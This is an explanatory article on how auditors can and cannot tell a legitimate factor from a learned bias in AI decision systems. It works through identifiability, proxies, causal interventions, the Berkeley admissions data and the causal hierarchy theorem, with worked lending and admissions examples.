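# Observationally equivalent explanations of AI decisions and how audits can tell them apart

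## When do two explanations of an AI's decisions count as observationally equivalent?

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Auditors, who may be regulators, outside researchers or the organisation's own staff, often start checking these systems for errors and unfair treatment by comparing how two groups fare. A gap between the groups is easy to measure, but its cause is hard to identify. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an employer that makes job offers to white applicants at a rate 20% higher than to black applicants. The employer's assessment may be biased, or the groups may differ in how often their members have the qualities the employer legitimately seeks. Barocas and colleagues write that deciding which explanation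 is correct can be "exceedingly difficult", especially for a researcher without direct access to the model or its training data.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data, so the data give no reason to prefer either. In an audit, one explanation is usually that the system responds to a legitimate factor, which is a characteristic that the audit's standard allows decisions to depend on. The other is that the system has a learned bias, which means that it learned in training to depend on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or on a stand-in for one, in a way the standard forbids.

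### A lender with two possible models

Imagine a lender with 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The form asks for income and postcode but not group membership, which the auditor knows from a separate survey. The auditor has only audited data, meaning inputs and outputs that the auditor observes but did not choose. In these data, steady income and postcode N always occur together. Seventy applicants from group A and forty from group B have both, and everyone else has neither.

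Model 1 approves anyone with a steady income. Model 2 approves anyone from postcode N.

| Application | In the audited data | Model 1 (income) | Model 2 (postcode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, postcode N | 110 times | Approve | Approve |
| No steady income, other postcode | 90 times | Refuse | Refuse |
| Steady income, other postcode | Never | Approve | Refuse |
| No steady income, postcode N | Never | Refuse | Approve |

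Both models approve 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and they agree on all 200 records. Another 20,000 records with the same pattern would leave the bottom two rows empty, so the auditor still couldn't tell the models apart. A single constructed application with steady income and a different postcode is enough to distinguish them.

Trained networks can give the right answers on ordinary test data and still fail when the inputs are edited. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built images of three handwritten digits, with digits of 5 and above in colours close to red and smaller ones close to green. The task was to pick out one digit by following a rule and report whether it was 5 or above. Image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind.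 When the researchers recoloured single digits or swapped them for digits from the other group, the networks departed from the correct, shape-based answer on 26% of the edits, because they had learned to rely on colour. The error fell to 3% when one digit in ten had a random colour during training, which supplied the missing combinations of digit and colour.

Chance can also determine which of two entangled features a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that receives annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which correlate strongly in lending data. The lender trains it 20 times on the same records, changing only the random starting point. SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a model's predictions among its inputs, can then rank income as the main driver in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. One lender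 could therefore get either Model 1 or Model 2 from the same data, so the difference between them need not reflect different intentions.

### Identifiability, and where the idea comes from

Economists met this problem long before anyone audited software. Ragnar Frisch was writing about it in the 1930s, and the term "identifiability" comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, according to Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*. The standard illustration, which Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, works through, is a market in which an observer records only the price *p* and the quantity *q* sold in each period. Two equations produce these numbers:

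- demand: *q* + α*p* + ε = *u*
- supply: *q* + γ*p* + η = *v*

Here *u* and *v* are unobserved shifts, and theory requires α to be positive (buyers want less at a higher price) and γ to be negative (sellers offer more). Koopmans then imagines a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and calls the sum "demand", then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and calls that sum "supply". If α is 1 and γ is −1, the price coefficient is 1/3 in the false demand equation and −1/5 in the false supply equation, so both have the sign that theory requires. Any price and quantity that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false ones, so no amount of market data can distinguish the two pairs.

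Koopmans called two such sets of equations observationally equivalent when they imply the same probability distribution of the outcomes for every value of the outside variables. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine its value, meaning that it is the same in every equivalent set of equations the assumptions permit. The definition of observational equivalence assumes that the full distribution is known, as if the observer had unlimited data. The problem is therefore different from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

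An assumption can rescue identification. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects how much farmers supply but has no influence on what buyers want. The prankster can no longer mix supply into demand, because rainfall would come along with it and give the forgery away. Demand is now identifiable, provided that rain really does affect supply, while the supply equation remains as obscure as before. The knowledge that did the work came from outside the price records, and the conclusion holds only, in Koopmans's phrase, "given the model (which is accepted as valid)". (By a "model" economists mean a set of permitted explanations. In AI the word means the trained system itself, and that is its sense from here on.)

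The lender's auditor could do the same. If reliable documentation showed that the model never receives the postcode, the auditor could rule out Model 2, and the same 200 records would be enough to show that the model relies on income. If the documentation were wrong, the auditor would reach a false conclusion and could not detect the error from the records.

Basse and Bojinov give the definition in a general form that suits audits well. An auditor lists every candidate model that the assumptions allow and keeps those that would have produced the observed data. A quantity is identifiable from those data if all the remaining candidates give it the same value. With Models 1 and 2 as candidates, the approval rate of group B is identifiable, since both give 40%, but whether an applicant with steady income from another postcode would get the loan is not. Data that can't distinguish two models may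 therefore still be enough to answer some questions, so an auditor has to say which question is at stake before calling the data inadequate.

Usage has broadened considerably since 1949. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counted over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. The original definition is still in use. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, applies it to monetary policy and stresses that equivalence depends on the class of explanations admitted at the start. The same survey describes a 1976 result by Thomas Sargent, in which two equations fit the record equally well and differ only in which one still holds after policy changes. In the lender example, if people with steady incomes began moving out of postcode N, two models that had agreed on every record would similarly start to make different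 decisions about real applicants.

### Causes, stand-ins and interventions

Why would steady income and postcode N go together? Perhaps a large employer in the district pays regular wages and houses its staff nearby. A job with that employer is then a confounder: a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either affecting the other. Suppose also that the employer has hired mostly from group A. Group membership now affects loan approval by one of two routes, depending on which model the lender runs:

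- Model 1: group → job → income → approval
- Model 2: group → job → postcode → approval

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. The last mediator is income on the route through Model 1 and postcode on the route through Model 2. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) use similar arrow diagrams to define bias and caution that several diagrams are typically compatible with the same observations.

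A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Postcode N is a proxy for group membership because 70 of the 110 applicants who live there (64%) belong to group A, compared with 30 of the 90 who live elsewhere (33%). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending models, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that combinations of features, such as a person's browsing history, can do so too. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, known as fairness through unawareness, therefore does not remove the information that proxies carry about it. Neither of the lender's models receives group membership, but both produce a 30-percentage-point gap.

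However, steady income is also a proxy by the definition. The same 110 people have both the steady income and the postcode, so the two features carry exactly the same information about group membership in these data. A strong correlation between a feature and a group is a fact about the applicants, and it does not show whether the model uses the feature.

An auditor needs an intervention to find that out, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and leaving everything that does not depend on it unchanged. Statisticians write *P*(approval | other postcode) for the approval rate among people who live elsewhere, and *P*(approval | *do*(other postcode)) for the rate after someone changes the postcode on every form. The observed rate is zero under both models. After the change, Model 1 still approves 110 of the 200 applicants, or 55%, and Model 2 approves none.

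*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the usual hierarchy of causal questions, from seeing ("What is?") through doing ("What if?") to imagining ("Why?"). *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that observational data alone cannot answer questions about doing, so a shop's past sales do not show how customers would react to a new price. Imagining covers counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, for example whether this applicant from group B, whom the lender refused, would have got the loan with a steady income.

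Even experiments cannot settle such questions about people, because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and run the same weeks again without it. If a model always returns the same output for the same input, an auditor can resubmit a refused application with one field changed and see whether the decision changes. But this test only shows how the model responds to different inputs. It cannot show whether the applicant would have had a steady income if the employer had hired more fairly, because that depends on events outside the model.

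### Three grades of equivalence

Two explanations can match more or less closely. In the weakest form of equivalence, they match only in their group statistics. For example, a lender that picked 70 names from group A and 40 from group B by lottery would have the same approval rates as Models 1 and 2, even though its decisions would depend only on group membership and chance. An auditor could not rule out the lottery from approval rates alone, but almost certainly could from individual records, because a lottery would refuse some people with steady incomes and approve some without.

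Two explanations match more closely when they give the same output on every audited record, as Model 1 and Model 2 do. The audited records then can't distinguish them, and only an application from outside those records can.

Two explanations are most closely equivalent when they predict the same output for every possible input. An example requires some background on how AI systems work inside. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights are the adjustable numbers used in those steps, and training sets their values. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes along the way.

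A third model, Model 3, first predicts the applicant's group from the postcode and stores the prediction in an activation. It then processes predicted members of group A and group B in separate branches, but both branches approve applicants with a steady income and refuse the rest. Model 3 therefore makes the same decisions as Model 1 on all four rows of the table and on every other possible application, even though only Model 3 predicts the applicant's group.

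Model 3's guess about an applicant's group currently never changes a decision, but the difference between Models 1 and 3 can still matter. If the lender retrained Model 3 and one branch shifted slightly, applicants with identical finances would start to get different decisions depending on their presumed group. A standard that forbids any use of the characteristic, even when it doesn't affect the result, would also distinguish the two models before any retraining.

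Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with a comparable mismatch. Their audit described each network with a simple diagram in which an internal unit represented the size of one digit, the "pointer", and determined which of the other two digits the network would judge. In three "bypass" networks, a separate component made that choice and the unit had no influence on it. Editing the images gave the auditors a correct account of how these networks behaved but did not reveal that the diagram was wrong about their internal workings. The auditors discovered this by setting the unit directly to a new value, which had no effect.

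Auditors have different kinds of access. Query access lets an auditor submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs, which is enough to distinguish Model 1 from Model 2 but not from Model 3. Internal access, often called white-box access, lets an auditor read and change the model's weights and activations. Some auditors also have outcome data, which are records of what later happened, such as whether a borrower repaid.

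### What the model responds to, and whether that is justified

Suppose the auditor submits the constructed application, the lender refuses it, and Model 2 turns out to be the one in use. The auditor then knows what the model responds to. Whether the lender may base decisions on postcodes is a separate question, which depends on facts about the world outside the model and on a standard for acceptable lending.

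Traag and Waltman define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they hold that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot settle. They define a disparity as any direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. They apply these definitions to redlining, in which American insurers and other firms denied services to people in certain areas. If using ZIP codes is unjustified, the insurer has a location bias, which produces a racial disparity under segregation. If using ZIP codes is justified but people of some races could not move into certain neighbourhoods, the racial disparity remains, but its source is in housing. The same reasoning applies to Model 1. If the employer in postcode N discriminated when hiring, approvals based on steady income pass that discrimination on, even though the lender responds only to income.

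Facts about the world matter because a lender will usually defend a factor by its link to repayment. Testing that defence for postcode N means finding out whether the postcode predicts repayment among people with equally steady incomes. The lender's own repayment records can't show this, because everyone it approved had both a steady income and the postcode, so the two factors are tied together in those records just as they are in the audited data.

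An auditor also cannot tell from a factor's name whether it is legitimate. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. If Model 1 counted wages but not benefits as steady income, its reliance on "income" could be unlawful.

Standards also change while models stay the same. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* summarises the two theories of harm that US antidiscrimination law recognises. Disparate treatment is the use of a protected attribute to make decisions. Disparate impact arises when a process that looks neutral produces disproportionate outcomes across groups, and a defendant can answer such a claim by showing a legitimate rationale. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to disparate impact as the "effects test" since 1977, according to a critical analysis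 by the National Consumer Law Center. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the reference through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect in July and provides that the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability.

Regulation B therefore allowed a challenge to the lender's postcode rule under the effects test in June but not in August. A challenger would now have to argue disparate treatment, for instance on the ground that postcode carries the same information as group membership. If the loans were mortgages, the Fair Housing Act would also apply, and the Supreme Court has held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The change to Regulation B may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged it in federal court on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026,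 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). An audit that recorded only "lawful" or "unlawful" would need redoing each time the law changed, whereas a finding that the model responds to postcode would hold for as long as the lender kept the model.

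## Why can output data alone fail to settle the matter?

The lender's 200 records did not show which applicants had repaid. With that information, an auditor could check how well a score predicts repayment in each group, but this check can fail completely to tell a legitimate factor from a learned bias. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves this with two scenarios in which group, repayment and credit score have the same joint distribution, meaning that each combination of values is as likely in one scenario as in the other. However, the best score uses group membership in one scenario and only a feature such as income in the other.

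### Two credit scores with identical statistics

In both scenarios, *A* is the protected attribute, which is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. *Y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and −1 if they default. *R* is the score that best predicts repayment.

In Scenario I, group membership affects repayment directly. The applicant's financial record, *X*₂, is connected to group membership only because it reflects whether the applicant is someone who repays.

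- *P*(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−2*ay*)), so 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay
- *X*₂ = *Y* + normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1
- *R* = *A* + *X*₂

The best score therefore adds a point for members of group 1 and deducts a point for members of group −1. If two applicants from different groups both have a record of 0.5, the one in group 1 scores 1.5 and the one in group −1 scores −0.5, so a lender that approves positive scores accepts the first and refuses the second. The adjustment improves prediction, because 95% of applicants who score 1.5 repay and only 27% of those who score −0.5 do. Hardt and colleagues say the score seems to be "profiling".

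In Scenario II, group membership affects income, *X*₃, and income alone determines the chance of repayment.

- Given *A* = *a*, *X*₃ is normal with variance 1. Its mean is *a* + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*a*)) and *a* − 1 otherwise
- *P*(*Y* = *y* | *X*₃ = *x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−2*xy*))
- *R* = *X*₃

This score never uses the group. Three steps are enough to check that the joint distribution of *A*, *R* and *Y* is nevertheless the same:

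1. The two groups are equally large in both scenarios.
2. Within a group, the scores have the same distribution. In Scenario I, *R* equals *a* + *Y* + noise, and *Y* is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*a*)). *R* is therefore normal around *a* + 1 with that probability and around *a* − 1 otherwise, which is exactly how Scenario II defines *X*₃.
3. Applicants with the same group and score have the same chance of repaying. The log-odds of repayment are the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. In Scenario II they equal 2*X*₃, or 2*R*, by definition. In Scenario I the group contributes 2*a*. A record of *x* contributes (*x* + 1)²/2 − (*x* − 1)²/2, which simplifies to 2*x*. The total is 2(*a* + *x*), which is again 2*R*.

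Any test that uses only the outcome, the group and the score must therefore give the same result in both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. One of them, equalized odds, requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people who repay, and also among people who default. Both lenders fail it, since with a cutoff of zero each approves 98% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 50% of those in group −1. Both lenders pass a second oblivious test, which requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate whatever their group.

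A lender can satisfy equalized odds by subtracting *A* from the score. In Scenario I this leaves *X*₂, which does not use group membership. In Scenario II it produces *X*₃ − *A*, which gives people with the same income different scores depending on their group. The lender cannot tell from the three variables whether the correction has removed the use of group membership or introduced it.

A defender of the lender can construct such a match whenever people with equal scores repay at equal rates in both groups. The defender postulates a feature that equals the score, and supposes that group membership affects this feature and that the feature alone determines repayment. That account fits the records perfectly even if the lender looked up each applicant's group. Giving the auditor a table with the features as unnamed columns would not help. In Hardt and colleagues' construction, *X*₃ is the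 sum of *X*₂ and a stand-in for the group in every row, so either scenario could have generated the whole table. The auditor has to know from another source that one column is income and what income affects.

Real audits often have only these three variables. Hardt and colleagues examined a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with statistics on score, race and later default. Among people who did not default, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to score above 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. The formula behind the scores is proprietary, and a gap of this kind could arise under either scenario. Hardt and colleagues therefore say that neither passing nor failing their criterion proves whether a score is fair, and they offer it as a way to find cases that need investigation. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine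 learning*, demonstrates the same limit with two causal diagrams that generate the same joint distribution but lead to different judgments about fairness.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

A well-known example from admissions shows that an auditor with more variables can rule out more explanations. Human committees made those decisions, but an auditor of an automated admissions system could face the same kind of data.

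For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 graduate applications. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if both sexes had been admitted at the same rate, a shortfall that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

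When Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible, most of the shortfall disappeared. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, for a total of 26 fewer, and six admitted significantly fewer men, for a total of 64 fewer. The overall shortfall arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected numbers separately for each department, they found that women had received about 60 more places than expected.

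This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or changes direction within the subgroups. Bickel and colleagues illustrated it with two invented departments. "Machismatics" receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each group. "Social warfare" receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each group. Neither department treats the sexes differently, but together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

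Department records can distinguish between explanations that fit the same overall gap in admissions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give a simplified example with two explanations for a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates. In the first, the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, regardless of sex, but 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science. In the second, the university ignores the department and gives men a 14-point advantage. An auditor who knew only the size of the gap could not tell which explanation was right. Admission rates by department would rule one out, because they would differ by 70 points under the first explanation and be equal under the second.

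The table below shows Berkeley's six largest departments, using figures from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. (That page gives 835 men for department A, apparently a mistake for 825.) The two columns of shares show how male and female applicants, counted separately, were divided among the six departments.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Share of all men | Share of all women |
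|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 21% | 1% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 12% | 32% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 7% | 21% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 14% | 19% |

Department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and each of the other departments admitted both at about the same rate. These rates alone do not establish that sex had no direct influence on the decisions, or even that it had none that harmed women.

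### Kruskal's objection

That conclusion requires assuming that men and women who apply to the same department do not differ in ability or in any other attribute that may properly count. Bickel and colleagues stated this assumption and acknowledged that it would be very difficult to test in practice.

William Kruskal objected, in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977, that comparing men and women within departments gives the wrong answer if some unmeasured factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. His example was the applicant's state of residence. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports the objection, builds its analysis on it, and adds the example of technical skill, which may lead people towards a department and also help them get in.

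A hypothetical case with 200 men and 200 women shows how such a confounder can hide a bias. Department 1 prefers state residents, and department 2 prefers non-residents.

| Admitted | Residents | Non-residents | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, men | 20 of 25 (80%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 50 of 100 |
| Department 1, women | 45 of 75 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 50 of 100 |
| Department 2, men | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 50 of 100 |
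| Department 2, women | 5 of 25 (20%) | 45 of 75 (60%) | 50 of 100 |

Both departments admit half of their men and half of their women, so a comparison by department shows no disparity. Yet each woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same residency status in the same department. The comparison hides this disadvantage because more women than men applied to the department where their residency status helped them. Residency status and sex are unrelated among all 400 applicants, with 100 residents of each sex, but they are strongly related within each department.

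An auditor who recorded residence would find the disadvantage. Without data on residence, these figures look exactly like those of a university that treats everyone alike. The opposite error is also possible, because a hidden common cause can produce a gap within departments even if the committees ignore sex.

### What the Berkeley data can show if hidden causes are possible

Bhadane and colleagues asked what can still be concluded from the Berkeley analysis if an unmeasured factor may affect both department choice and admission. They still assumed that department choice and admission cannot affect an applicant's sex, that no hidden factor affects both sex and either of the other two variables, and that the records are not a skewed selection of applicants.

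Suppose that sex has no direct influence on the decisions. Each applicant would then either get into a given department or not, if they applied there, and the answer would not depend on their sex. Let *q* be the share of applicants who would get in. Since nothing links sex to the hidden factors, *q* is the same for men and women. The men who applied and got in all belong to this share, so they make up at most *q* of all men. The women who applied and were unsuccessful all fall outside it, so they make up at most 1 − *q* of all women. For every department *d*, then:

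*P*(applied to *d* and admitted | man) + *P*(applied to *d* and refused | woman) ≤ 1

The same holds with the sexes swapped. These are cases of the instrumental-variable inequality, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. (An instrument is a variable that affects an outcome only through some other variable. If the decisions ignore sex, then sex is an instrument that affects admission only through department choice.) The general form is

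max over *d* of Σ over *a* of max over *s* of *P*(*d*, *a* | *s*) ≤ 1

where *d* is the department, *a* the decision and *s* the applicant's sex.

If the data violate the inequality, sex must have had a direct influence, given the assumptions. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that, with two sexes, two possible decisions and any number of departments, any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a model in which sex has no direct influence. Models with a direct influence can generate the same data, so the auditor cannot tell whether there was one. The inequality is the same whether the auditor defines fairness as the absence of a direct influence, as equal admission rates after an intervention on sex and department, or as the same decision for each individual whatever their sex.

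Bhadane and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to apply the test to a finite sample. They started with a flat prior, which treats all possible probabilities for the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision as equally plausible, and updated it with the records of the six largest departments. They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, and all of them satisfied the inequality. The probability that the true distribution satisfies it is therefore above 99.999%, and the result held for a wide range of other priors. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, whereas Bickel and colleagues had found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

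The verdict is correct under the stated assumptions, but the application figures alone guaranteed it, whatever the admission decisions were. A violation is possible only if the percentage of male applicants who applied to a department and the percentage of female applicants who applied to it add up to more than 100%. The largest such sum in the table is 44%, for department C. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and refused every woman, the data would have satisfied the inequality.

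The bounds on the direct effect show the same weakness. Imagine that everyone had applied to department A, first with all applicants as women and then with all of them as men. The direct effect is the difference between the two admission rates. It can be no lower than

*P*(applied to A and admitted | woman) + *P*(applied to A and refused | man) − 1

and no higher than

1 − *P*(applied to A and refused | woman) − *P*(applied to A and admitted | man)

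For department A, the range runs from −84 to +80 percentage points, so the department may have greatly disadvantaged women or greatly favored them. The range is so wide because 69% of the men and 94% of the women applied elsewhere, and if hidden factors are possible, the department's treatment of its actual applicants doesn't show how it would have treated the rest.

Bhadane and colleagues also analysed 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women between 2011 and 2021. Here the gap did not disappear within academic fields. If no hidden factor affects both the choice of field and the award, the data show that the awards were unfair. If such a factor is possible, fairness is again undecidable. The records are the same in both analyses, so the change of verdict comes entirely from the assumption. (This analysis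 used only sex, field and award. The dataset also has information on supervisors and committees, which might narrow the possibilities.)

### A direct influence that leaves no trace

Even if an auditor could rule out hidden common causes, equal rates within departments would not prove that the decisions ignored sex. Bhadane and colleagues show this with an example that uses XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical operation that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

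Suppose an admissions committee tosses a fair coin for each applicant to two departments, A and B. Men applying to A and women applying to B get in on heads, and everyone else gets in on tails. Every applicant has a 50% chance of admission, so an auditor would find no real difference in admission rates between the sexes in either department, however many records they collected. Yet every decision depends on sex, because changing an applicant's sex while keeping the toss and department the same would reverse the result.

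An experiment that assigned sexes and departments at random would not detect the influence either, because the admission rate would stay at 50% in every group. To detect it, the auditor would have to compare the two decisions for the same applicant with the same coin toss. If the rule used something on the form instead of a coin, such as whether the application number is odd or even, the pattern would be obvious to anyone who had that column.

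The example is contrived, since the influence cancels out only if the coin is perfectly fair. Researchers often assume that such exact cancellations do not happen, which is reasonable for many natural processes but less safe for a system whose designer wants to pass an audit.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

These cases are instances of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The hierarchy has three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and data from one level almost never determine the answers at the levels above. For example, for almost any system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

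"Almost" here means that exceptions exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the result using a different definition of a negligible set, and again found that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only in exceptional systems. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for such assumptions as part of what defines the field.

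A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how badly observations can mislead. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of these resistant patients also develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a drug for it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looks very helpful in the records because most of the people who receive it would have done well anyway.

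Bareinboim and colleagues also calculated a result at the level of imagining: about 2% of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it. They could calculate this only because they had written down every mechanism in the example.

The theorem does not rule out answering some causal questions from observations alone. For fairness, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from it that an analyst who has only observations, as most do, must make some assumptions about the mechanisms before making claims about them.

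### What output data can still do

Output data can refute hypotheses. At a hypothetical firm, an AI system decides which applicants get job offers. Of all the male applicants, 60% apply for a particular job and get an offer, and 30% apply for it and do not. Of all the female applicants, 35% apply for the same job and get an offer, and 55% apply and do not. The share of men who apply and get an offer plus the share of women who apply and do not is 115%, which violates the instrumental-variable inequality because it exceeds 100%. No hidden factor influencing both job choice and offers can explain this, so under the assumptions that Bhadane and colleagues made, sex must influence offers other than through job choice.

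By the formulas above, the same figures also imply that being a woman lowers the chance of an offer for this job by between 15 and 35 percentage points. The range is 20 points wide because its width always equals 200 minus the sum of the two application shares, in percent. At Berkeley, where applicants spread over many departments, the range was never narrower than 156 points. At a firm with a single job, the width would be zero, and the simple difference in offer rates would equal the direct effect.

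These conclusions hold only if the assumptions do. A hidden factor that affected both sex and offers would undermine them. For example, the firm might have recruited its male applicants from better universities, so that its records held a skewed selection of men. Allowing for such factors can turn a finding of bias into an undecidable case but not the reverse, so Bhadane and colleagues expect their verdict on Berkeley to hold regardless of how applicants came to be in the data.

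An auditor can also allow for a hidden factor of limited strength, rather than assuming that none exists or that it could have any strength. Kilbertus developed tools to calculate how unfair a seemingly fair model could be if hidden confounding stayed within a stated limit. The auditor can then report how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the finding, and experts in the field can judge whether such a factor is plausible.

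Audits of AI systems have one advantage over the Berkeley case. A committee may respond to an impression from an interview that nobody wrote down, but a model's output depends only on its inputs and any random numbers it draws. With a complete log of the inputs, an auditor can rule out unrecorded influences like that impression, so Kruskal's objection no longer applies to what the model responds to. It still applies if the log omits some inputs, or if the auditor wants to know why applicants from the two groups have different inputs.

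Even a complete log can't show how a system would treat combinations that never occur. Bhadane and colleagues include an extreme case in which every applicant is a man. A system could be set to admit 10% of men and 90% of women, but its records would show no association between sex and admission because they include no women. The two empty rows in the lender's table create a milder form of the same problem.

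## How do causal assumptions separate a fair influence from an unfair one?

An auditor who assumes which variables can affect which others can draw much stronger conclusions from the same records. A causal diagram represents these assumptions with arrows. An arrow from sex to admission means only that sex may affect the decision directly, while omitting the arrow rules out a direct effect. As Plečko and Bareinboim point out, the assumptions therefore lie in the missing arrows.

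With a diagram, the auditor can divide a gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part follows the arrow from the protected characteristic to the decision. The indirect part passes through a mediator, such as the choice of department. The spurious part comes from a confounder, and it would remain even if the characteristic had no effect on anything.

### Splitting an admissions gap

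Suppose a university has a hard department that admits 20% of its applicants and an easy one that admits 60%, and neither considers applicants' sex. Among women, 80% apply to the hard department, compared with 20% of men. The university then admits 28% of women (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%) and 52% of men, and the 24-point gap is entirely indirect, arising through applicants' choice of department.

Now suppose that each department also lowers women's chances by 5 percentage points. The university then admits 23% of women, and the gap grows to 29 points. To split this gap, let *Y*(*s*, *d*) be the decision that an applicant would receive if their sex were *s* and they applied to department *d*, and let *D*(*s*) be the department they would choose if their sex were *s*. E is the average over all applicants.

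- Controlled direct effect in department *d*: E[*Y*(woman, *d*)] − E[*Y*(man, *d*)]
- Natural direct effect: E[*Y*(woman, *D*(man))] − E[*Y*(man, *D*(man))]
- Natural indirect effect: E[*Y*(woman, *D*(woman))] − E[*Y*(woman, *D*(man))]

The controlled effect is the change in the admission rate when everyone is assigned to the same department and their sex is then changed. It is −5 points in both departments. The bounds for Berkeley's department A concerned an effect of this kind. For the natural effects, applicants choose their own departments, but the calculation requires a hypothetical figure, the admission rate of applicants whom the departments treat as women but who choose departments as men do. That rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 55%, or 47%. The natural direct effect is 47 − 52 = −5 points, and the natural indirect effect is 23 − 47 = −24 points. They add up to the whole gap because the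 47% cancels out.

If departments penalise women by different amounts, the direct part depends on whose choices of department are used as the baseline. For example, if only the hard department penalises women, by 10 points, the university admits 20% of them and the gap is 32 points. The formulas above weight the penalty by men's choices. Few men apply to the hard department, so the direct part is 2 points and the indirect part is 30. An auditor could also ask how women would fare if they kept their own choices but the departments treated them as they treat men. Their admission rate would rise from 20% to 28%, so the direct part would be 8 points and the indirect part 24. Both splits are correct, but the second shows how much the penalty lowers the admission rate of the women who actually apply. An audit that reports a direct effect without naming its baseline could understate that reduction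 by a factor of four.

An average can also completely hide a direct influence. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero. The effect is a 3.6-point disadvantage when calculated for women alone, who are younger on average in this example, and the full 20 points when calculated for each age group.

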